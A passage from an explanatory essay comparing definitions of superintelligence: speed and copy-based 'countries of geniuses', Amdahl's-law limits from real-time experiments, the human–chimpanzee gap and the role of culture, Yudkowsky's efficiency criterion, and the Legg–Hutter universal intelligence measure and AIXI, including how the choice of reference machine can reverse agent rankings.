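Human brains are an existence proof for prize-winning ability in biology, mathematics and novel writing separately, but nobody has ever had it in all of them at once, as Amodei's model would. The country could still work without such a mind, because different groups of copies could be tuned for different work, as Amodei suggests.

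How much thinking the country does in a year is the number of copies times their speed:

| Copies | Speed, relative to a person | Person-years of thinking in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 50 million |
| 50 million | 10 | 500 million |
| 50 million | 200 | 10 billion |

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) gives the population of 50 million and the tenfold speed, and also describes AI systems as able to run hundreds of times faster than people. On this measure, the country would do more thinking than the 8 billion people alive at the higher speed, but not at the tenfold speed. If the copies never rest and a person works 2,000 hours a year, multiplying any figure in the last column by 4.4 converts it to working years.

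The DeepMind threshold is much lower. At ten times human speed, 20,000 expert-level copies would do the expert group's 200,000 person-years of thinking in one year. A million copies at fifty times human speed would do 250 times as much in the same time, but only 1/160 of what Ngo's 8 billion people could do.

Everything so far follows from the definitions and would hold even if the thinking were worthless. For example, a million copies that spend a year trying to prove a false statement do 50 million person-years of work without proving it.

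Speed and copying also produce different results from the same amount of thinking. If all the work is thinking, *n* copies at speed *s* need at least *W*/(*ns*) years and at least *L*/*s* years, where *W* is again the total work and *L* is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. A million copies at fifty times human speed have the same *ns* as 50 million at normal speed, but the fast copies can finish a ten-year chain of reasoning in 73 days, while the slow ones need ten years. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything that a comparable group can, at least as well. Groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but *Superintelligence 5* argues that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn.

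Speeding up a mind may not raise the cost of a given amount of thinking. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), about a society of emulated minds, estimates that the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. The same money would then buy a million minds running at fifty times human speed or 50 million running at human speed. Fast minds would, however, experience long delays when talking over long distances. A signal through optical fibre takes at least 0.17 seconds to go from London to Sydney and back. That is 8.5 seconds to a mind running at fifty times human speed, and about two days to one running at a million times.

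The brain does not think at either speed, and the argument that a machine could is based on hardware. By Bostrom's figures, digital components switch about ten million times as fast as neurons, and signals travel between them about two million times as fast. Neither ratio measures how fast a mind would run, because a transistor does much less than a neuron and heat limits how hard engineers can run a chip.

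Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with better hardware. Software can take in several books in seconds. Extra computing power lets it think faster or consider more possibilities at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to another computer, perhaps even while running. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. The copies can share experience by replaying one another's records or, if they are identical, by averaging the changes that learning makes in each.

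Exact copying removes the time it takes to train people. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and each of those people spent years learning the job. With machine researchers, a company could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Judging whether so many identical minds would achieve more than a few requires evidence about groups.

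A huge working memory is different because it improves a mind instead of multiplying it. Somebody who could hold a whole library in mind at once would notice connections that nobody else could. A machine with all six advantages would therefore exceed human quality in at least one respect, but the view that human quality is enough relies only on speed and copying.

### Work that has to wait

In 2009, Bostrom told the website Edge that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If machines remove that limit, something else will become the limit, such as how fast cells grow, the weeks concrete takes to cure, or the five years it takes to test whether a drug prevents deaths over five years.

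Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs running on several processors, gives the size of the effect. If a share *r* of a project has to happen in real time and the rest is thinking that runs *s* times as fast, the whole project runs

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten years, one of them spent waiting for experiments. At fifty times human speed, the nine years of thinking shrink to about nine and a half weeks, and the project takes 1.18 years. No speed of thought can bring it below one year, so it can never go more than ten times as fast.

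| Share of the project in real time | Gain at 50 times human speed | Gain at a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 34-fold | 100-fold |
| 10 per cent | 8.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 50 per cent | 2-fold | 2-fold |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in real time, thinking a million times faster than a human instead of fifty times faster makes little difference. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case, because nearly all of its development had to happen in real time. Scientists settled its sequence in January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public, and US regulators authorised it that December. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of eleven months. Faster thinking might have saved much more in the preceding decades, when researchers were learning how to make mRNA vaccines.

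In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern applies the law to a room from a Japanese cartoon in which a year passes for every day outside. Scientists in the room could not order a part, run a trial or ask a colleague, and Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the room. An emulation running 365 times as fast as a person would be much better off because it could stay online, though a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes. It also would not age, and it could slow down or work on something else while it waited.

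Working on other projects while waiting gets more done, but it does not finish any one project sooner. A country of geniuses with a thousand projects like the one above could complete them all in 1.18 years if it had a thousand laboratories. Amdahl's law limits how quickly each project can finish, and the number of laboratories limits how many can run at once. Mathematics needs no laboratories and almost no waiting, so the gain there could come close to the full speed-up. AI research falls in between, since a fast researcher still has to wait for large training runs.

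Amodei expects biology to speed up about tenfold, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of getting a century's progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment take time and rarely work on the first attempt. Under Amdahl's law, minds running at fifty times human speed could achieve even a tenfold speedup only if no more than about 8 per cent of the work had to happen in real time. That share seems low for a field where animal experiments take months. His forecast therefore relies on pursuing many discoveries at once and on needing fewer experiments for each.

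Amodei argues that biology lacks ideas more than experiments, and cites CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, as evidence. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Some of that delay was probably due to a lack of facts, however, since no experiment showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. More thought might have led somebody to do that experiment earlier, but it could not have replaced it. Amodei concedes that particle physics is clearly short of data, because physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.

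A reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, because human failings, institutions and laws are more of an obstacle than he allows. Amodei answers such doubts by saying that obstacles fixed in the short run may be overcome later. For example, intelligent systems could develop tests on cells that replace tests on animals, or help improve how regulators run trials. In Amdahl's terms, *r* would shrink over time, and the limit on speed would rise.

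Real-time work also causes a problem for the DeepMind definition of ASI, which requires a system to work about ten times as fast as the experts. If more than a tenth of a task must happen in real time and that part can't be shortened, no system can meet the requirement. The definition has to leave such tasks out or count only the time spent thinking.

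## Minds as far above people as people are above apes

Speed and copying help only with work that a mind can already do. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster still could not follow a proof in geometry. Bostrom's third form of superintelligence concerns limits of this kind. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* gives his definition as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This nearly repeats the term it defines, so most of the meaning comes from his comparisons. *Superintelligence 5* reports two of them, one between people and other animals, the other between people with and without some mental ability. Someone who has lost the ability to understand language cannot summarise a novel, and neither can a thousand such people working together. Similarly, a quality superintelligence could do intellectual work that no number of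 people could do in practice, even if it were no faster or better at the work people already do.

The definition needs the words "in practice" because a person with enough paper and time could work through the machine's program by hand and arrive at its answers. If that took a billion years, the task would still be out of reach, so the definition also needs a time limit, as Ngo's does.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. In a passage that *Book Review* quotes, it defines a superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every problem of either sort, except those, such as tic-tac-toe, where people have little room to improve. It is less clear whether the comparison is with one person or all of humanity, because the book also describes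 the worry as a machine smarter than "humanity collectively".

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think much depends on the wording. They point out in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book, that people won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever explains this, much as people could talk about fire before they understood combustion. Another supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity but still finds a "clear and qualitative gap". Pointing to the gap works well for chimpanzees and people because we can observe both, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a similar gap separates us from some future machine.

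### An agent whose mistakes nobody can predict

Yudkowsky has another definition that doesn't need a scale or an analogy. An agent is "efficient" relative to a person or group in a domain if it never makes a real error there that they can systematically predict. The Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* splits this into two conditions.

An agent is epistemically efficient if people cannot predict how its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high. The machine could use any reasoning that would reveal the error, and would already have corrected it. Formally, if *X* is the true number, *A* the agent's estimate and *I* everything a person knows, the person's expected value of *X* − *A*, given *I* and *A*, is zero.

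An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if its plan satisfies the agent's own preferences at least as well as the best plan the person can think of. Suppose somebody predicts that a machine built to make paperclips will use method X, but you can see that method Y would make more paperclips. If the machine is efficient relative to you, it will not use X unless Y has a flaw or X has a merit that you missed.

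Share prices come close to the first condition. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict whether they will rise or fall over the next month. A good chess program meets the second condition relative to an ordinary player. If one of its moves looks strange, the player should take that as a sign that they have overlooked something. Companies meet neither condition, and Arbital concludes that they are not superintelligences. When a company's shares jump because it has sacked its chief executive, investors had evidently recognised a mistake that the company kept making, sometimes for years.

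On this account, an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain would almost surely be superintelligent. This test excludes some machines that the speed definition includes. For example, people habitually underestimate how long their own projects will take, and a sped-up human mind with the same habit would fail the test because anybody could correct its forecasts.

But efficiency is a minimum standard and does not measure how far ahead one mind is of another. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players are each efficient relative to the other, and neither is superior. To capture a gap like the one between species, the definition would have to require both that the machine is efficient relative to humanity and that humanity's estimates and plans are full of errors the machine can predict. The minimum standard is also very high. A machine that surpassed every research institute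 on Earth but reliably overestimated next week's rainfall would not meet it. An unnamed critic replying to the article similarly complains that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes something nearer to Bostrom's idea. An agent is strongly "uncontainable" in a domain if people don't know all the rules there and might not recognise its solution even when told of it in advance. The example is an eleventh-century person looking at the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. This example is awkward because that person had the same kind of brain as the engineer who drew the blueprint, and lacked only the physics discovered since. The main point in dispute is whether the gap between people and apes is also mainly a gap in accumulated knowledge.

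### The argument from chimpanzees

The case that a quality superintelligence is possible usually runs as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar.
2. A modest biological change, over about six million years, led from an animal that fishes for termites with twigs to one that has walked on the Moon.
3. Evolution had not reached the best possible design when this happened.
4. So a further change could produce a mind as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

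Soares gave the first two steps in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He said that a chimpanzee's brain is very close to a person's, but that people can do far more. Neuron counts support the first step. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brains into a uniform soup and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Her estimates for a chimpanzee, whose brain is about a third the size, are roughly 28 billion and six or seven billion. Among primates, including people, the number of neurons grows almost in proportion to the brain's mass. Rodent brains scale differently, and one with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms.

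The number of neurons in a brain doesn't explain the gap by itself. An African elephant has about 257 billion, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than six billion are in the cortex. The number in the cortex isn't a sufficient explanation either. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons there, more than twice as many as a person, and isn't known to have invented anything, although its flippers would make it hard to build things.

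The third step has good support. MIRI's *The Problem*, from the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, notes that a wider birth canal would have made walking upright harder, which limited how large human brains could grow. That limit is anatomical, and computers do not have it. People are also bad at mental arithmetic, which evolution had no reason to perfect. Bostrom, quoted on organism.earth, calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He reasons that we filled the niche because we got there first. If brains improve slowly and civilisation starts soon after they become good enough, the first species to start one will have brains only just good enough.

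"Soon after" is imprecise, since *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before anybody farmed. Even if Bostrom is right that humans are just above one threshold, it follows only that greater intelligence is possible, not that there is a second threshold to cross. A larger brain might produce a new kind of thinking or just more of the present kind.

The fourth step is therefore an extrapolation, like the one from bustards to a twenty-tonne bird. Chimpanzees and people are an existence proof that one such gap is possible between minds with similar brains, but we have no example of the next gap. Nobody knows of a law that would stop minds from improving, which is a reason to take the extrapolation seriously. But nobody has a theory of intelligence as good as the theory of lift, so such a law might exist without our knowing it.

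### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If people simply had more of a general ability than apes, they should lead on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each individual spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and the social ones concerned learning from others, communicating, and working out what others see or intend. These are the proportions of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks:

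| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Tracking a reward as it changes place | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| All social tasks | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
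| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The children had no overall lead on the physical tasks but a very large lead on the social tasks, especially in copying a solution. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that most other human abilities develop from what children learn through those skills.

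The result is striking, but the comparison has weaknesses. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were about two and a half and had many years of brain growth ahead. Their equal scores therefore don't show that an adult without schooling would reason about sticks and cups no better than a chimpanzee. The children had also been talking for about a year, so culture had already influenced them.

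Guessing also pulls the physical scores together, because it was possible to succeed by luck on 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. The orangutans still came out clearly behind, and the children beat both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, all except the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example. That ability would be closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

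### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) argues for the importance of culture with stories of capable adults in unfamiliar places. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took 129 men to the Canadian Arctic with several years' supplies. Ice trapped their ships near King William Island and all the men died, in a region where the Netsilik Inuit had hunted seals and raised children for centuries. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and lived largely on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. Improperly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills wasted away despite eating plenty of it. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

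The Netsilik presumably had no better brains than Franklin's officers, but they had a stock of techniques that no individual could have invented in a winter, and probably not in a lifetime. The same pattern appears on a larger scale in human history. People lived by hunting and gathering for most of the species' existence and now build particle accelerators with much the same brains.

All of these cases compare people with people, so they cannot show that brains contribute little to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Roald Amundsen reached King William Island in 1903, spent two winters there learning from the Netsilik how to dress, build and travel, and came home. No chimpanzee could have learned the same skills. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months, and she never learned to speak. In the 1970s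 Herbert Terrace's team taught signs to another chimpanzee, Nim, and Terrace concluded that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers and had no grammar. Deaf children in Nicaragua, by contrast, had no shared sign language when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s, but they created one within a few years, and younger pupils gave it a richer grammar.

It makes little sense to ask what percentage of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from brains, just as it makes little sense to ask how much of a field's area comes from its width. Most of the gap would disappear if people had no culture, but most of it would remain if chimpanzees were given human culture. Brains and culture can each be said to account for nearly all of the gap, because neither has much effect without the other.

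The balance between individual reasoning and cultural learning still matters for what a better machine could do. If people's advantage is mainly that each brain reasons better, improving one machine's reasoning might be enough to put it far ahead of everyone. If the advantage is mainly that people learn from one another and keep what they learn, a better reasoner would start with existing human knowledge and have to add to it by experiment, much as people do, so its lead would grow gradually. That lead could still become large. Culture took many thousands of years to produce science partly because people teach slowly and forget, which would be less of a problem for machines that copied their learning exactly.

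### Steps that happen only once

A stronger objection is that the jump from apes to people was of a kind that cannot recur. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) identifies two things that people have and chimpanzees lack entirely. One is symbolic language, with which people build theories, and the other is technology that improves from one generation to the next. A later mind could have better theories and better tools, but it could not repeat the change from having none to having some. For example, we can already predict the positions of the planets with great accuracy, so a later mind could only make those predictions more precise.

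Vinding draws on two writers who deny that a superior mind would baffle us as we baffle animals. Robin Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish have no abstract understanding, whereas people have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds. Ramez Naam gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star. He can calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime and how long a signal from another such brain would take to reach it.

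This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would be wholly incomprehensible, but it doesn't address Bostrom's claim, which is about what a mind can do. Naam can work out the computer's power supply but none of its discoveries. Similarly, a person can understand in outline how a chess engine chooses its moves and still lose to it every time.

Vinding is also right that the step from having no language to having it can be taken only once. It is hard for people to tell whether other such steps remain. A chimpanzee could not have listed grammar and algebra among the things it lacked, and if people lack something comparable, we should expect to have no name for it. The lack of a name is not evidence that such a thing exists, and the physicist David Deutsch argues that it does not, because human thought can in principle reach any explanation.

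### The range among people

*Why do people think humans are stupid?*, a forum discussion, cites John von Neumann, who did major work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design with a brain of roughly the usual size. He is an existence proof of a mind well above the ordinary human one. He is not an example of a mind as far above people as people are above apes, because other mathematicians could read his proofs and build on them, while chimpanzees cannot do this with any human's proofs.

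The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that human genes allow for far greater intelligence. Suppose that *N* genetic variants affect intelligence independently, and that each is equally likely to add or subtract a small amount *a*. The standard deviation across people is then *a*√*N*, and somebody with every favourable variant would be *aN* above the mean, which is √*N* standard deviations. With 10,000 variants, that is 100 standard deviations.

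Hsu's calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond any person who has ever lived. Breeders have taken some traits a long way. Canadian researchers raised two strains of chicken on the same feed, and at eight weeks the birds from a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and those from a 2005 strain weighed 4.2. But fast-growing chickens are prone to leg and heart problems, and breeding made the birds larger without making them a different kind of animal. The calculation gives some reason to think that brains could improve greatly, but no reason to think that the improvement would produce a new kind of mind.

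The lower end of the range is less informative. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* notes that injury or illness can impair a human mind to any degree, up to death. A dead brain may closely resemble a living one, but a machine that only matches a dead brain is not much progress. The gap between a severely impaired person and a healthy one is therefore weak evidence of how far apart two working designs are.

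Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is already wide compared with the gap between the best humans and perfect performance. A beginner rates about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. Carlsen would then be about 2,600 points above a beginner and 700 below perfect play. But much of the human range reflects study, because a beginner can gain a thousand points through practice with the same brain. Chess also has a definite best result that careful players can often achieve. Curing diseases or designing materials may not have a ceiling so close to human performance.

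### How hard the last step was

Even if another step is possible, it might be extremely difficult. Some writers infer that it would not be, because the last step happened so quickly. *Superintelligence FAQ* says that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people, with only minor changes to the brain. From this, it argues that it would be ridiculous to expect AI to take longer over the second stretch than the first.

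Shulman and Bostrom give a reason for caution beyond the selection effect that any species able to ask the question will find that it evolved. In an illustration they borrow from Hanson, each person has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. The harder locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but the people who succeed spend about the same time on each of them, twenty minutes or less. This would still be true if one of those locks took a million years on average. So the time a hard evolutionary step took on Earth is a poor guide to how hard it was.

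The same model does limit the number of hard steps. The time left after the last hard step tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard step and the next. Earth has been habitable for over four billion years and has perhaps one billion left, which suggests around five hard steps spread over the whole period. If the last step fell among our recent ancestors and the other four fell at random over 4.5 billion years, the chance that one of the four also fell within the past six million years is about 4 × 6/4,500, or one in 190. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step separates us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

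A single hard step is enough to undermine the argument from speed, and the search for that step may have begun before the human and ape lineages split. Crows, elephants and octopuses all learn well and use tools, and the last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Evolution has therefore produced clever animals several times, which is good evidence that ordinary cleverness does not require extraordinary luck. Only one lineage has built a civilisation, perhaps because the last step is very hard, or because the first species to take it leaves no room in the niche for a second.

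These inferences assume that we should reason as if we were a random sample of all observers. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist, and so for the view that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom leave the choice between the rules open. Under either rule, they are estimating how hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence, and producing intelligence beyond ours could be easier or harder.

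### What would settle it

Better experiments on apes could narrow the dispute about the past. Testing children and chimpanzees repeatedly as they grow up would show when, and on which tasks, the children pull ahead. It would not cleanly separate the effects of brains from those of culture, because it would be unethical to raise a child without culture.

Only an actual example could settle whether a mind can be as far above people as people are above apes, and identifying one would take care. A machine that outperformed every laboratory might do so because of its speed, its many copies or its knowledge. A fair test would run a single copy at human speed, give it the same information and tools as a large team of experts, and set it problems that the team had failed to solve after years of work.

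If the machine succeeded, the next question would be whether it could teach people its method. If experts could learn the method in a few years, the gap would be one of knowledge. Amundsen closed such a gap by learning from the Netsilik in two winters, and a bright reader from the eleventh century could presumably learn enough physics to understand an air conditioner. If no one could learn the method from a patient teacher in a lifetime, as no chimpanzee has learned geometry, the machine would have the kind of superiority that Bostrom describes. A proof of ten billion easy lines would still be hard to classify, because people could check any line without ever being able to grasp the whole.

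## The mathematical ideal of a general agent

Unlike the definitions so far, *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) does not measure machines against people. It treats intelligence as a single quantity that any agent, such as a chess computer or a person, has to some degree, and it defines the maximum of that quantity.

Legg and Hutter start from ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists, and take the common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To formalize this, they describe every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, it should always guess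 one. With biased coins, a good agent notices the bias after a while and changes its guess.

The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- *π* is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
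- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal computer, the "reference machine".

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves the environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

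The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58.

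### A world with three environments

Suppose that only three environments exist, and that in each of them the agent presses a left or a right button ten times.

- **Right** pays 0.1 for every press of the right button.
- **Switch** pays 0.1 for every press that differs from the one before, so the first press pays nothing.
- **Trap** pays 1 after the tenth press, but only if the agent has never pressed right.

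One agent, Stubborn, always presses left. The other, Learner, starts with left, repeats any press that earned a reward and changes buttons after any press that didn't. In Right, Learner wastes one press and then collects nine rewards. In Switch, every second press earns a reward. In Trap, Learner's first press earns nothing, so it tries the right button and loses the prize.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Stubborn's reward | Learner's reward |
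|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switch | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trap | 5 | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.031** | **0.288** |

Learner's score is 0.9/4 + 0.5/8, and Stubborn's is 1/32. Real environments need much longer programs, but the arithmetic is the same.

The full score also ranks flexible agents above specialised ones. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very simple program that records which actions have paid off, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. They don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a system was superhuman in any of the earlier senses.

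### How AIXI works

AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It works in three steps and repeats the last two for as long as it runs.

1. **Prior.** Before observing anything, AIXI gives every computable environment a weight of 2^(−*K*). This is Solomonoff's prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s for predicting sequences.
2. **Updating.** After each observation and reward, it multiplies every environment's weight by the probability that the environment gave to what just happened, and divides by the probability that the whole weighted mixture gave to it. An environment that ruled out what happened drops to zero.
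3. **Planning.** It works through every possible course of future actions and responses, calculates the expected total reward under the weighted mixture, and takes the first action of the best plan.

AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, an experiment that is likely to improve later decisions already has a high expected reward, so the planning step selects it.

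In the three-environment world, the ideal agent presses right first. If it gets a reward, it is in Right and keeps pressing the same button, for a total of 1. If it gets nothing, the reward in Trap is already lost, so the agent alternates buttons and collects 0.9 if it is in Switch. Its score is 1/4 + 0.9/8, or about 0.363, and no agent can do better.

But it gets nothing in Trap, where Stubborn gets the full reward. AIXI is optimal in the same limited sense. No agent has a higher weighted average over all computable environments, but another agent may do better in any particular environment. Genewein and colleagues add that a more specialised algorithm might beat AIXI on a given set of benchmarks, even if both learned from the same data. AIXI would overtake it only once the set of tasks was broad enough.

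### A maximum that nobody can compute

No computer can run AIXI or compute the Legg–Hutter score, because both depend on *K* for each environment. Finding *K* means finding the shortest program that describes the environment, but some of the shorter candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all of those.

The definition is still coherent. Legg and Hutter compare it with the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but we still know what the definition means, and statisticians can test for many regularities. However, AIXI itself can't have an existence proof, because any instance would have to do something that computers cannot do. Only approximations could exist, unless physics turns out to allow more than computers can simulate.

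In principle, an agent can approximate AIXI as closely as you like. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a lookup table. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, an agent can copy AIXI's choices for the first *k* steps, do anything afterwards, and still score almost the same. If each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the table has to cover 90 steps to come within 0.01 of the maximum score. Even if the environment could give only two responses at each step, that would take about 10²⁷ entries.

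Size is one obstacle to building the table. Another is that its entries are AIXI's choices, and there is no general method for calculating them. The theorem shows that a suitable table exists as a mathematical object, which is much weaker than having an actual table.

Practical versions are far more limited. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated scores by testing agents on randomly generated programs in a variant of BF, a programming language with a handful of commands. Joel Veness, Hutter and others built an approximation of AIXI that learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. Genewein and colleagues report that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computation for steady gains in score, and that the better ones are still impractical.

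They do see a link with present AI systems, because training a large model to predict text from the whole internet is a little like approximating Solomonoff's predictor, and planning software on top of the model would supply AIXI's third step. They take this as some reason to think current methods face no fundamental theoretical barrier to superintelligence, but say the arguments are incomplete and inconclusive. Even if they are right, a method that would approach the ideal with unlimited computing power may remain far from it with any amount people can afford.

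### Changing the reference machine

The more serious difficulty is that *K* depends on the reference machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so changing the machine changes *K* by at most the interpreter's length. For this reason, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers have usually treated the choice as mostly unimportant. But the weights depend exponentially on *K*. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, the relative weight of two environments can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ or more.

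A much smaller change can reverse the ranking of Stubborn and Learner. Suppose a second machine has a built-in instruction for Trap and needs slightly longer programs for the other two environments.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Stubborn's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Switch | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trap | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.5** | **0.072** |

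No value of *K* has changed by more than four bits, and both agents behave as before. But Stubborn is now the ideal agent, because the prize in Trap outweighs anything the other two environments could give. Experience doesn't correct this. If the agent keeps pressing left, all three environments give no reward for the first nine presses, so the weights don't change. The same ideal agent would score only 0.031 on the first machine.

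Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has this problem too. For any computable policy, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Some reference machine gives that environment nearly all the weight. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as the policy's expected future reward exceeds a tiny threshold, *ε*. If the policy predicts a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, AIXI will do the same, although random guessing would get half of them right.

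"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" calls this a "dogmatic prior". As a result, some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on another machine, and every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. AIXI is therefore the best possible agent only relative to a choice of machine, which the theory does not settle.

Changing the machine does less harm to Solomonoff's method of prediction. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that the change adds only a constant number of errors when the method predicts a computable sequence. A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the action that would prove the prior wrong.

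Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two agents unless one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents act differently after the same history, there is an environment that rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another that does the opposite. Giving enough weight to the environment that favors an agent puts that agent ahead.

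Legg–Hutter scores also don't have to form a smooth scale. Genewein and colleagues use them to picture a continuum from human-level AI to AIXI, but Leike and Hutter describe a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where the first action brings either full reward forever or none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

### Looking for a natural machine

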